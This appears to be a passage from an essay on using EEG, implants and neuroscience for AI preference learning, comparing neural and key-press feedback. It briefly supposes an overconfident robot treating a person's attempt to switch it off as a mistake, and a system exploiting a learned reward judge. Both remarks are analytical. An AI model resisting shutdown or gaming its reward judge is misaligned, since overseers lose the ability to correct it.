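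Another practical problem is that decoders usually need training for each user. Gherman and Zander wrote in October 2025 that current systems still needed a lengthy calibration for each task, person and type of electrode, although BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg credits Zander with developing "universal classifiers" that work immediately for new people. In the conversation study, the two men who heard the surprising sentences each judged 534 cursor jumps first, and the two who played the spelling game spent about eight minutes on calibration.

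## Which source teaches a system more per hour of a person's time?

Brain recordings produce far more data per hour than conversation does. One of the EEG systems used in *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training* (Vukelić, Bui and colleagues, 2023) took a 24-bit voltage measurement from each of 64 electrodes 250 times a second, which is 384,000 bits a second. But the researchers only wanted to know whether the person thought a robot had just made a mistake. A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit, so even a perfect decoder couldn't extract more than that about each move. The rest of the data comes from other things, such as blinks, alertness and electrical noise.

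### How fast people can express themselves

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits a second, although the senses take in about a billion. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains that this estimate counts only the differences that change the outcome of a task. Pressing a key harder doesn't change the text, so it adds nothing. The rate for typing is characters per second multiplied by the information in each character. English is so predictable that a character carries only about one bit. Someone who types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, therefore produces about 10 bits a second, and someone who types 40 words a minute produces about 3.

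*What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites estimates that speech carries about 39 bits a second in its sounds and about 13 in its words. The figure for words is more relevant to preferences, since a travel assistant needs the word "aisle" but not the details of how its user pronounced it.

Implanted electrodes can let a paralysed person move a cursor by trying to move. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* explains how researchers measure the speed of such devices. Each correct selection from *N* targets counts as log<sub>2</sub>(*N* − 1) bits, and each wrong selection cancels a correct one. With eight targets and a net rate of one correct selection a second, the device carries 2.8 bits a second. The user sends these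 messages deliberately, as she would with a keyboard, so if she uses the cursor to choose a window seat, the system learns a stated preference.

A fast output can also contain little information from the person. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*, published in November 2025, describes a volunteer with a Neuralink implant who can't speak but produces synthetic speech at a normal conversational speed. The chatbot Grok helps by suggesting and drafting his replies. If it offered four equally likely drafts of 20 words each, his choice would supply only two bits. Speaking 20 words takes about eight seconds, so at 13 bits a second the reply would contain about 100 bits. A system that learned his preferences from the wording would therefore be learning mostly from Grok.

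Caltech's news release *Thinking Slowly* says Zheng and Meister's study suggests that brains would communicate through a neural interface at the same 10 bits a second. Jiang is more cautious, because the existing estimates all come from people using their bodies, and people could have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that nobody has measured.

But this limit hardly matters yet for learning preferences. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early demonstration of RLHF, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips using about 900 comparisons between short video clips, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Each comparison contains at most one bit, so the person supplied at most about a quarter of a bit per second, and she spent most of the time watching the clips and deciding between them. A system could get more information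 from her by letting her add a sentence explaining her choice, which requires no new hardware.

### What one judgement is worth

Decoders make mistakes, so a decoded judgement contains less than one bit. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely and that a source reports the right one with probability *p*, whichever it is. The information in each report is then

$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

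This is one bit at *p* = 1 and zero at *p* = 0.5. In the table, the 95% figure for key presses is an assumed rate of agreement with the person's judgement. The other two figures are the accuracies of the decoders for satisfied readers and false statements.

| Source | Accuracy | Bits per judgement | Readings needed to equal one key press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key press | 95% (assumed) | 0.71 | 1 |
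| EEG, satisfied or dissatisfied reader | 81% | 0.30 | 2.4 |
| EEG, true or false statement | 66% | 0.08 | 9.5 |

An accuracy of 66% may sound like two thirds of the way to certainty, but it removes only 8% of the uncertainty.

The last column gives theoretical minimums, which assume that the system combines readings across many judgements as efficiently as possible. *Efficient human-machine control with asymmetric marginal reliability input devices* describes an interface for unreliable inputs that achieved about 50% to 75% of the theoretical rate. At that efficiency, one key press would be worth about 3 to 5 readings from the better decoder and about 13 to 19 from the worse one. For a 95% chance of getting one judgement right by majority vote, a system needs 5 readings at 81% accuracy or about 25 at 66%.

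The readings also have to be independent. If a decoder classifies surprise as disagreement, it may make the same error every time a reader is pleasantly surprised, and averaging more readings won't correct it. Researchers also can't easily get 25 fresh reactions to one sentence, because by the third time the person sees it, they know what it says.

Even without these problems, decoding reactions to text would save little time. In the satisfaction study, each answer stayed on the screen for 12 seconds. If rating it by hand takes another two, skipping the rating lets a person get through 300 answers an hour instead of 257, or 17% more. But each decoded judgement carries 58% less information than a rating, so the total falls from about 180 bits an hour to about 90. Even that figure favours the decoder, because it only had to distinguish the most extreme ratings.

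### Feedback without interruption

Neural feedback compares better when a system acts quickly and somebody is watching anyway. Suppose a robot makes 50 moves and then fails. An observer who presses a key once at the end provides at most one bit about the whole attempt, and the robot still has to work out which moves were bad. A decoder that read her reaction to every move would provide up to 3.8 bits, even at 66% accuracy, and would link each reading to a particular move. If she would be watching the robot anyway, because she works beside it, only the set-up would take extra time.

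Most attempts to do this use the error-related potential, the brain's response to noticing a mistake. Once researchers have trained a decoder on a person's reactions to moves they had labelled right or wrong, she watches a robot that is still learning. After each move, the decoder estimates the probability *p<sub>t</sub>* that she saw an error, and the system converts this into a reward. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, use the rule

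$$r_t = r_{\text{env},t} + \alpha\,(0.5 - p_t)$$

Here *r*<sub>env,*t*</sub> is the ordinary reward, which rises when the robot finishes the task and falls when it collides with something, and *α* controls how much the brain signal counts. If the decoder gives a 90% probability that the person saw an error and *α* is 0.3, the reward for the move falls by 0.12. If the probability is 50%, the reward doesn't change.

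The ordinary reward in such experiments is *sparse*, meaning that the robot gets it only rarely, such as at the end of a successful attempt. An untrained robot that moves at random may almost never succeed, so it has little to learn from. Even poor advice about individual moves can help it reach its first successes.

### A keyboard against an EEG cap

Vukelić and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons between feedback from EEG and feedback from key presses. A simulated robot arm had to carry a yellow block to a red target without hitting a wall. Three people gave feedback through EEG, and three others pressed "y" for a correct move and "n" for an incorrect one. The EEG users first watched 400 moves for calibration. All six people provided 1,000 labels each while watching the robot move, and a neural network learned from the labels to predict which moves the observer would approve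 of. The network guided the robot's exploration early in training, and the robot gradually switched to what it had learned from the ordinary reward.

The researchers also made a worse version of each keyboard user's feedback by reversing presses at random with a probability of 30%. They trained ten robots with each set of labels and scored them by how often they succeeded, with a penalty for taking a longer path than necessary:

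| Feedback | Average score for each person's robots | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| EEG | 0.59, 0.33, 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Keyboard | 0.65, 0.62, 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Keyboard with 30% of presses reversed | 0.69, 0.48, 0.67 | 0.61 |
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Vukelić and colleagues conclude that EEG feedback can speed up learning about as well as explicit feedback. With three people in each group, the difference between the groups could easily be chance, in either direction. The keyboard results also suggest that the test wasn't sensitive enough to compare the two kinds of feedback. Reversing 30% of the key presses reduces the information in each one from 1 bit to 0.12, assuming the original presses were perfect, yet the robots' mean score hardly changed. Presumably 1,000 labels were more than this task needed, so a source with much less information per label could do nearly as well. A better test would compare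 the robots after 50 or 100 labels.

The results within the EEG group are stranger, because the robots that learned from the lowest-scoring decoder did best. The researchers measured each decoder by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bad move a higher error score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the three decoders scored 0.77, 0.65 and 0.53. The researchers may have mislabelled the results, or the 0.53 decoder may have been better than its score suggests, since it was tested on only 60 trials (15% of 400). Near-random advice may also have helped the robots simply by changing how they explored. A control group of robots with purely random advice would have shown whether it did.

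We learn even less about preferences from this experiment. Before each move, a green arrow showed participants which way the robot should go, as calculated by a path-finding algorithm. Participants therefore only had to notice whether the robot followed the arrow, which the computer could have checked itself. The EEG users also watched 1,400 moves, compared with 1,000 for the keyboard users, so they spent more time giving feedback that was, at best, equally useful.

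### Recorded reactions to a different robot

Kim and colleagues tested their reward rule on a simulated arm that had to pick up an object and carry it past obstacles. The arm succeeded 22% of the time with no human feedback and 37% of the time with *α* = 0.3, although the spread was very large (± 38 percentage points without feedback and ± 45 with it). At *α* = 0.5, success fell to 14%, and the arm had fewer collisions on average than without feedback. Kim and colleagues suggest it had become too cautious. The rule allows this because a robot can keep collecting small rewards for unobjectionable moves without ever finishing the task.

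The decoders were trained on other people's EEG, so they needed no calibration for the person whose reactions they read. But the EEG came from a public dataset, recorded while the 12 people watched a different robot, not the simulated arm. Kim and colleagues fed these recordings to the decoder in sequence and give no rule for matching each one to a move by the simulated arm.

The matching could have worked in two ways, and neither would show that the arm learned from people's judgements of it. If the recordings played in order, a good move by the arm might have been paired with someone's reaction to another robot's mistake. The feedback would then be unrelated to the arm's moves, and any improvement must have come from something else, such as extra variety in its exploration. If the program instead picked a recording of a reaction to an error whenever the arm made an error, it already had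 a record of which moves were wrong, and the EEG would only have added realistic noise to the correct answers.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) use the same dataset in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, and say openly that they replayed the recordings. By the end of training, the robot succeeded 39% of the time with EEG feedback, 0% with the sparse reward alone and 54% with a detailed, hand-designed reward. They suggest that such feedback can teach a robot how far people like it to stay from obstacles, but the people in the recordings never saw these obstacles, so their reactions can't contain that information.

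### A larger comparison

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) collected many more key presses by asking online workers to watch a computer player move through a maze and press one key for a right move and another for a wrong one. The player moved every 1.5, 1 or 0.5 seconds, and the researchers received 281 responses in total. They excluded anyone who labelled fewer than half of the moves, which removed a quarter of the 87 workers at the slowest speed.

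The remaining participants still did poorly. At the slowest speed, they correctly labelled 74% of the right moves and 53% of the wrong ones. At the fastest speed, they caught only 22% of the wrong moves. In the EEG experiments, where the player moved every 1.5 seconds, a decoder applied to recordings from 12 people watching the maze correctly identified 70% of the right moves and 73% of the wrong ones.

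If right and wrong moves are equally common and every missing key press counts as a wrong answer, these results amount to about 0.06 bits per move from key presses and 0.14 from EEG. The EEG decoder therefore provided more than twice as much information in this experiment, and the earlier assumption that a key press is 95% reliable was far too optimistic for a task this fast.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because anonymous workers at home may have paid less attention than volunteers in a laboratory. A system can also detect a missing key press, so it needn't count one as an answer. Most of the workers said they would need 1.5 to 3 seconds per move, or longer, to label everything correctly. If the game slowed to one move every three seconds and their accuracy rose to 95%, they would provide about 860 bits an hour, compared with about 330 for EEG at the original speed. A researcher can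 slow down a simulation or a recording, but not a car in traffic, so neural feedback is most useful when the system has to learn from live events that happen too fast for people to respond to each one.

The table below compares the main examples on the same scale. The first two rows assume 95% accuracy, and the second also assumes two seconds per rating.

| Task | Source | Judgements per hour | Bits per hour |
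|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing short clips | Key press | 900 | 640 |
| Reading 12-second answers | Key press | 257 | 180 |
| Reading 12-second answers | EEG | 300 | 90 |
| Watching a maze at 1.5 seconds a move | Key press | 2,400 | 140 |
| Watching a maze at 1.5 seconds a move | EEG | 2,400 | 330 |

These figures are upper limits on what a system could learn, because they count every judgement as new. The maze recordings covered only 71 distinct wrong moves, so after a few minutes an observer is mostly repeating earlier judgements. A bit about whether a maze player moved towards the exit also reveals much less about a person's preferences than a bit about which of two answers she likes.

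### Getting more from fewer answers

Xu and colleagues also found a way to use far less feedback. At first they used a person's reaction to every move the computer player made while learning, which took an average of about 2,070 labels per person. They then showed each person 20 sample attempts in advance, learned a reward function from the reactions and used it for the rest of the training. This took about 506 labels, and the player learned faster as well. At 1.5 seconds a move, the viewing time would fall from 52 minutes to 13. The method assumes that an observer is more likely to approve of better moves, much like the Boltzmann formula, so it tolerates some wrong labels. It doesn't require EEG, and would also reduce the number of key presses if people gave feedback that way.

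Choosing the right questions can save even more time. Suppose a navigation app needs to learn how many extra minutes, from 0 to 64, a driver would accept for a scenic road. It first asks whether she would accept 32, then keeps asking about the midpoint of the remaining range. Six truthful answers narrow the range to one minute. With randomly chosen times, the app would need about 126 answers on average. Even if a device let her answer twice as fast, the random questions would take as long as 63 answers at her normal speed, about ten times as long as the six well-chosen ones.

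Well-chosen questions could help a decoder too. Finding the right minute takes six bits, which requires at least 9 key presses at 95% accuracy, 20 decoder readings at 81% or 80 at 66%. A noisy decoder could therefore outperform a perfect keyboard if its questions were better chosen.

Conversational systems need even fewer answers because they start with an idea of what people tend to want. In the test with real people, Hyk and Saisubramanian's system asked at most five opening questions. The answers contained little information about what each person wanted, but the language model had already learned which preferences usually go together. A person who says that her knee is bad doesn't have to list every flight of stairs she would rather avoid. A model could in principle apply the same knowledge to decoded reactions, but it can infer much less from "she reacted badly to the third sentence"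 than from a reason.

### Set-up, scale and consent

A person can answer a question on the phone she already owns, but EEG requires someone to fit a cap or headset and usually calibrate a decoder. The most accurate systems use conductive gel, which takes careful preparation. Vukelić and colleagues tested both gel and a dry headset that was quicker to put on. In their first study, the best decoder's average AUC was 0.91 with gel and 0.84 with the dry headset. They later used the dry headset for live feedback with three decoders, which all scored below 0.84.

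Calibration matters less if people use the device for a long time. If fitting and calibration take half an hour, the maze figures, which favour EEG, put key presses ahead at first, and EEG overtakes them after about 52 minutes. Xu and colleagues also found that a decoder trained on one simple game could work on another. A decoder trained on an egg-catching game had an average AUC of 0.81 on the maze. This removes the need to know the right moves in the new task before calibrating. Transfer varies between games, though, and a decoder trained on a cursor game averaged only 0.69 on the maze.

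Implants could provide clearer signals, but very few people have them. Scientific American reports that roughly 90 people had received implants to control assistive devices over two decades, and that no such device had approval for general clinical use as of November 2025. Many thousands of people own consumer EEG headsets, but these pick up overall states such as alertness and anxiety more readily than particular judgements. By contrast, a chatbot can ask any of its users a question.

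Answering a question also lets people decide what to reveal. Someone who tells an assistant that she dislikes a hotel doesn't have to mention that the price worries her, but a headset that records her reactions might pick up that worry too. Jiang notes that a classifier may identify a preference before the person has turned it into a position she is willing to express, and proposes that the user select and confirm what counts as her message. This would protect her but remove much of the time saved, since confirming a decoded reaction takes about as long as pressing a key to report it.

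Legal protection for neural data is patchy. In 2024, the non-profit Neurorights Foundation examined the data policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies. Nearly all gave the company complete control over users' data, and most of the companies could sell it. According to Scientific American, Chile and four US states had passed laws protecting direct recordings of nerve activity by November 2025. In September 2025, three US senators proposed requiring the Federal Trade Commission to review how the law should protect such data. UNESCO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development have also issued guidelines.

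The ethicists Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany think laws of this kind cover too little, because they protect the recording but not what a company infers by combining it with other data. The purpose of preference learning is to make such inferences. A company could delete a user's EEG and keep a reward function that reveals her politics or her state of mind. The same is true of a reward function learned from clicks or conversations, so a rule about inferences would have to cover all three sources. Farahany and colleagues have proposed a legal duty for developers to act in their users' best interests, like a doctor's duty to a patient.

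### Is a faster link only a constant-factor gain?

One argument implies that even a much better device would make little difference. In the LessWrong essay *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav argues that a person at a keyboard can probably do everything that a person with a brain-computer interface can do, such as giving feedback to a learning system or checking its plans, only more slowly. If the interface doubles a supervisor's speed and the AI system then becomes twice as big, fast or intelligent, the advantage is gone.

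Suppose an AI system takes 1,000 actions an hour and a supervisor can check 100 of them, or 10%. A device that doubles her speed raises this share to 20%, but it falls back to 10% when the system doubles its output. If someone has to inspect every action, no fixed speed-up can keep pace with a system whose output keeps growing. But supervisors don't always need to inspect a fixed share. A random sample of about 400 actions is enough to estimate how often a system makes ordinary mistakes, to within five percentage points, whether the system took ten thousand actions or ten million. For this task, doubling the supervisor's speed remains useful as the system's output grows. Sampling helps much less with rare, disastrous actions, which a sample of 400 would probably miss.

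The argument is weaker still for learning preferences, although niplav lists giving feedback in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning among the things a keyboard user can already do. A user doesn't have more preferences when the AI system is larger. If it takes ten hours to learn what she wants from a home assistant, a device that halved this would save her five hours, and later making the system larger wouldn't cancel the saving. Someone who can't speak or move may otherwise have almost no way to communicate, so for them the gain isn't a constant factor. After collecting the arguments, niplav rated research on the technology about 1.5 times as valuable for AI alignment as before.

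The factor is often below one. In the reading example, replacing the rating with a decoder halved the information per hour. When the factor is above one, as in the fast maze game, the system reaches the same limits sooner. Even if a navigation app could observe, in one hour, a thousand trips by the driver who has her two routes mixed up, it would still be left with about 0.68 bits of uncertainty.

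## Would neural data solve the problems that behaviour leaves open?

Neural data is slow and expensive to collect, but it could still be worth having if it settled questions that behaviour never can. For example, an app that uses only trip data can never put the probability that the driver on the scenic road loves scenery above about 82%, because she may have her two roads mixed up.

Suppose she now reads the sentence "The motorway is faster" while wearing an EEG cap, and a decoder checks whether her brain responds as it usually does to false statements. Her brain should respond that way only if she has the roads mixed up. If the decoder is right 66% of the time, like the existing one, one "false" result lowers the probability that she loves scenery from 82% to 70%. Five such results, if they were independent, would lower it to 14%. So brain data could distinguish a false belief from a desire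 in cases where her trips can't.

The app could also ask her which road she thinks is faster. If people report such beliefs correctly 90% of the time, one reply of "the scenic road" lowers the probability to 33%. A better argument for brain recordings is that they might help resolve the ambiguity between planners, which questions can't remove either.

### Seeing the mechanism

Most of the planners that could explain a person's behaviour probably don't match how anyone's brain works. The brain of someone who smokes regardless of the consequences should work differently from the brain of someone who weighs them. With a detailed enough view of a smoker's brain, researchers could tell her about a new health risk and trace how her brain used that information in reaching a decision. If the information changed how her brain evaluated smoking, they could rule out the planner that ignores rewards,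 even if she still smoked that evening.

This test would not rule out the pair with both signs reversed. Suppose a circuit gives each option a firing rate and selects the option with the highest rate. We could say that the rate represents how good an option is and the brain picks the best one, or that the rate represents how bad it is and the brain picks the worst. Both descriptions fit the same cells and connections.

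Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the theorem about planners, made a more general version of this point in 2020. He distinguished three kinds of access to an agent:

| Access | What an observer knows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | What the agent does in every situation | Which internal process produces the behaviour |
| White-box | The internal process, as parts and connections without names | Which parts are beliefs and which are preferences |
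| Structured white-box | The same process with every part correctly labelled | In principle, nothing |

Perfect behavioural data provide black-box access, and perfect brain recordings would provide white-box access. Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide from the first to the second, since the shortest program that reproduces some behaviour is often a useful model of it. He argues that simplicity fails as a guide to the next step, which is labelling the parts of the brain as beliefs, preferences or the "action selector". One can give nearly the whole brain the last label and reduce beliefs and preferences to wires that pass information along. This silly labelling is simpler than the sensible one because it has fewer boundaries to describe.

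Even a reasonable-looking labelling can be wrong. Suppose two groups of cells feed a circuit that multiplies their outputs to compute how attractive the coast road is today. One group's output is 0.5 and the other's is 0.9, so the result is 0.45. The circuit does the same multiplication whether the driver gives a clear view a 50% chance and cares about views a lot, or is 90% sure of a clear view and cares about views only moderately.

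We could show her a weather forecast and see which group changes, but this test relies on one of the assumptions Armstrong suggests building in, that beliefs change faster than preferences. That is usually true, but an advertisement can change what someone wants in thirty seconds, and some people hold a false belief for life. Armstrong's answer is to add many such assumptions, for example that a red face and shouting indicate anger, or that people whose preferences suddenly change are often going through a personal crisis. With enough assumptions, perhaps only something that is clearly a preference would fit them all. But people have to supply these judgements, because the recordings don't contain them.

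One objection is that a system might find the right division by itself because it is useful for prediction. Someone who knows that a hockey team wants to score in its opponents' goal can predict what happens when the teams switch ends. Without the idea that the team wants something, she would need a new description of its movements for each period. Armstrong replies that people find the division easily because they already have a theory of mind, and that a machine without one may not, though he accepts that this is worth testing. The hockey example also involves skilled players who know the rules. For someone who smokes and wishes she didn't, several divisions predict equally well, and the example doesn't help us choose between them.

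There may also be no part of the brain that could correctly be labelled "preference". A person's preferences might depend on thousands of features of her brain, and an observer could calculate them from those features even though her brain never does, much as no single car contains the average speed of the traffic. In that case, an observer who had labelled every part correctly would still have to work out how to calculate her preferences from them.

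### What a decoder learns from its labels

Researchers attach meaning to a brain signal by matching recordings to ratings or choices, a step called *grounding*. A decoder can therefore inherit errors in its labels, as in the satisfaction study. Suppose researchers recorded the smoker's brain for a month and trained two decoders on the same recordings, one labelled with what she does in the evening and the other with what she tells her doctor. When she next looked at a packet of cigarettes, the first decoder might classify her as preferring to smoke and the second as preferring not to. Better electrodes would make both decoders more accurate at predicting their own labels, but would not resolve the disagreement, which comes from the labels.

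A decoder can still be more accurate than its labels. Suppose 100 recordings look alike because they all come from people reading an answer they disliked, but 20 of those people pressed the wrong key. Training will associate the shared pattern with dislike because most of the labels are correct. The decoder then classifies all 100 recordings correctly, including the 20 that were mislabelled.

An engineer who checked the decoder against the ratings wouldn't notice. If 20% of the ratings are random mistakes and the decoder is right about people's real reactions 90% of the time, it agrees with the ratings only 74% of the time:

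$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

It would look worse than the raters, who are right 80% of the time, even though it is better. To discover this, the engineer would need an independent standard, such as what the same people say about the answers when they reread them a week later.

Errors with a pattern are harder to remove. Suppose the 20 people gave a good rating out of politeness. The decoder can correct their ratings only if they are a minority and their politeness leaves no trace in the recording. If 60 of the 100 were polite, the decoder would learn to label dislike as satisfaction. And if people who are about to be polite show a slightly different brain response, a flexible decoder can learn that difference and reproduce their polite ratings. More detailed recordings make this second problem worse because they are more likely to contain such a trace.

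A more promising approach is to collect the labels where people have little reason to distort them, then use the decoder elsewhere. For example, volunteers could rate answers anonymously, without knowing who wrote them, and researchers could then apply the decoder to people talking to someone they don't want to offend. This assumes that dislike produces the same brain activity in both settings. The approach resembles Shah and colleagues' method of learning someone's planner from tasks with known rewards, and it has the same weakness. It is also hard to say which setting would be undistorted for the smoker, since her craving and her regret are both sincere.

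Some supporters of brain recordings hope to measure many reactions at once, not just approval. A reader may find a joke funny, slightly disgusting and embarrassing, but she can't rate it on fifteen such scales while she reads. A decoder might be able to measure all of these reactions. However, researchers would have to calibrate it for each scale separately, by showing people things that are disgusting or embarrassing and asking about them.

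A system that is overconfident in its decoder could also become harder to correct. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot that is uncertain what a person wants has a reason to let her switch it off, because she may know better. That reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain of her preferences. This is harmless if the decoder is right, but if it misclassifies craving as preference, the robot may treat her attempt to stop it as a mistake.

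### Is there a value signal to find?

Grounding would be easier if the brain stored a person's values in one place. niplav suspects it doesn't, citing a 2021 paper by the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv. niplav also thinks it unlikely that the brain separates what someone wants for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else, at least in a form an AI system could use.

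Many researchers who study decisions think the brain has a value signal. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported an experiment in which monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. Some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, fired according to how much the monkey valued the drink it chose, as inferred from its choices, regardless of which juice it was. The milkshake study found something similar in people.

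Hayden and Niv argue that such findings don't show that brains choose by comparing values. On their alternative, people and animals often learn directly what to do in a situation, without calculating what each option is worth. The Boltzmann formula shows why it is hard to tell the difference. With *β* = 1,

$$\log \frac{P(\text{scenic})}{P(\text{motorway})} = r(\text{scenic}) - r(\text{motorway})$$

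The left side is how strongly the driver is inclined to take the scenic road, and the right side is how much more rewarding it is for her. The activity of a cell that responded only to her inclination would therefore match the difference in reward perfectly, even if nothing in her brain represented a reward.

In experiments from Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory, published in 2020, electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex changed monkeys' choices. This is good evidence that activity there helps to cause choices, but it doesn't establish that the activity represents value, because stimulating a learned inclination would presumably change choices too. A more informative test is to change an outcome without giving anyone time to practise. If the driver hears on the radio that there is fog on the coast, a signal based on value should drop at once, while a learned inclination should persist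 until she has driven through the fog.

People probably choose both ways, comparing values when they book a holiday and following habit on the way to work. If so, a decoder that read the driver's inclination on her commute would give the app another record of her habits, which her trips already show.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has found a different division, between what he calls *wanting* and *liking*. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. When researchers destroyed nearly all of the dopamine in rats' brains, the animals stopped seeking food and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips when someone put sugar in their mouths. Rats with increased dopamine worked harder for sweet food without any sign that they enjoyed it more. With his colleague Terry Robinson, Berridge has proposed that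 addiction makes drug users want the drug more and more, even if they like it no more than before.

This is probably the best example of how brain data could help with the smoker. If recordings showed a strong wanting response and hardly any liking, that would be evidence against the theory that she picks the best option, if enjoyment is part of what makes an option good. It would also be a reason for caution about existing decoders. The nucleus accumbens, which helped predict choices in the crowdfunding study, plays a large part in wanting, so a decoder trained to predict choices from it might count every craving as a preference.

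Wanting and liking are both different from valuing, though. Someone training for a marathon may not want to get up on a wet morning or enjoy the run, but may still be glad afterwards that nobody talked her out of it. Even if a scanner measured wanting and liking perfectly, someone would still have to decide how much each should count against her own judgement.

### Studying how brains form values

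Some researchers want to use neuroscience to learn how brains in general come to have values, so that engineers can build an AI system that acquires good ones. This approach doesn't require reading anyone's preferences.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has the most detailed theory. Adam Marblestone describes it in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. Byrnes divides the brain into a *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex and builds a model of the world from experience, and a *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which evolution has largely fixed. The steering subsystem provides the rewards, some for obvious things like food and warmth, and others for play, exploration or attention to faces.

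But people also care about things that evolution couldn't have specified in advance. Marblestone's example is the shame of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The steering subsystem has no concept of a scientist, so something has to connect the learned concept to the inborn reaction. Byrnes proposes that circuits called *Thought Assessors* make this connection. Each one learns to predict a particular response of the steering subsystem, such as goosebumps, crying or laughter, from whatever the learning subsystem is currently representing. A baby laughs when someone tickles it because it senses a little danger but is otherwise safe. Over the years, the assessor for laughter learns which thoughts come before that response, until a purely verbal joke can trigger laughter.

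If Byrnes is right, his theory would partly answer Armstrong's point about labels. A circuit that has learned to predict crying has a natural label, because researchers can see which inborn response it predicts. Knowing the inborn responses would help them interpret the learned part of the brain. But one of the most important of these circuits predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, and it presumably gives the smoker's thought of a cigarette a high score.

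The evidence so far is suggestive. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which fits the idea that evolution put its detailed instructions there. But those regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which might require many cell types. In young songbirds, dopamine cells respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird is trying to copy, so rewards can depend on something learned. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine cell, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. Marblestone says the theory's details are far from validated and that testing it would probably require very large brain-mapping projects.

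The theory's relevance to AI also depends on how engineers build future systems. Byrnes expects those systems to end up with something like the brain's division between learning and steering. Marblestone acknowledges that if large language models turn out to be sufficient, the theory offers little insight into AI safety.

In *Neuroscience and Alignment*, Baker argues more broadly that studying the brain could turn a philosophical problem into a scientific one, because the brain is a working example of a system with human values. Baker hopes that a fairly small set of mechanisms generates those values. If producing them takes the whole brain, Baker argues, a model trained by RLHF must be missing some necessary part, and only a digital copy of a brain would be safe.

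That last step doesn't follow, because a system might reach acceptable judgements without doing what a brain does, just as a pocket calculator gets the same sums right as a person by a different method. One reader also objected to an earlier step, on the grounds that someone has to decide what counts as a value before looking for the mechanism that produces it. Another argued that our moral reasoning fits the bodies and societies we have, as a puddle fits its hole, and that the same algorithms in a brain hundreds of times larger might produce something quite different. Baker replied that this would make the problem hard, but it would still be a technical one.

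*Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay in The Transmitter by a co-author of Mineault and colleagues' review, suggests a more limited target. Neuroscientists could study how people work out what someone means by an ambiguous instruction and how they balance several rewards against each other, since people are good at both. This would be useful for preference learning, because Armstrong thinks a machine would need the assumptions people use to understand one another. The essay acknowledges that scientists still know little about how brains balance rewards or simulate other minds.

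### Is missing information the obstacle?

All of these proposals assume that AI systems don't know enough about what people want. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) questions that assumption. It discusses the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, which had long warned that human values are too complicated to write down. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, a man who wants his mother out of a burning building wishes for her to be further away from it but forgets to say that he wants her unhurt, so the genie throws her out.

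GPT-4 doesn't make that sort of mistake. Barnett argued that it could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and answer in plain words. Engineers might therefore be able to describe an outcome to a later model, ask how good it is, and use the answers as a reward function. Barnett claimed that this would go a long way towards giving a system something correct to care about, but not that it would make the system care about it.

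Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected an advanced AI to have trouble predicting which outcomes people would approve of. He thought the hard part would be shaping its preferences. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because a lot of detail has to get into the system's goals, and adding it to the system's knowledge doesn't achieve that. Barnett answered that MIRI's earlier writing had treated both tasks as difficult. Much of the discussion that followed was about who had said what, which matters less than whether having a model that understands values makes it easier to build one that acts on them.

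Sceptics in the discussion compared Barnett's proposal to phoning a friend. A programmer can easily write code that dials a random number and asks whoever answers what is good, but nobody thinks that solves the problem. Others replied that the person on the phone would be slow and wouldn't know the situation, whereas a language model can follow every step of another system's reasoning. I think this reply is right about speed, and RLHF already uses a reward model as a learned judge in roughly this way. But a powerful system that searches for outcomes the judge scores highly may find ones it scores wrongly, so the judge has to be reliable in cases very unlike the ones people have checked.

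The same discussion, under Barnett's essay, produced indirect evidence for Armstrong's point about labels. Some participants said that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences, and others asked how anyone could know that it doesn't share them. Engineers can read and change every number inside a language model, which is far better access than any scanner gives to a brain, but one participant pointed out that access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee understanding them. If researchers can't agree on whether a fully visible network has preferences, a complete recording of a person's brain might not settle what that person prefers.

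Barnett's argument is also about values that most people share. A model can correctly predict that nobody wants their mother thrown out of a window and still be unable to predict whether a particular smoker would welcome a reminder on Monday. Brain recordings would add little to what models have already learned from text about shared values. There is more left to learn about individual preferences, as the mixed results with digital twins suggest, but asking the person will often be the easiest way to learn it.

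### A model that went beyond its instructions

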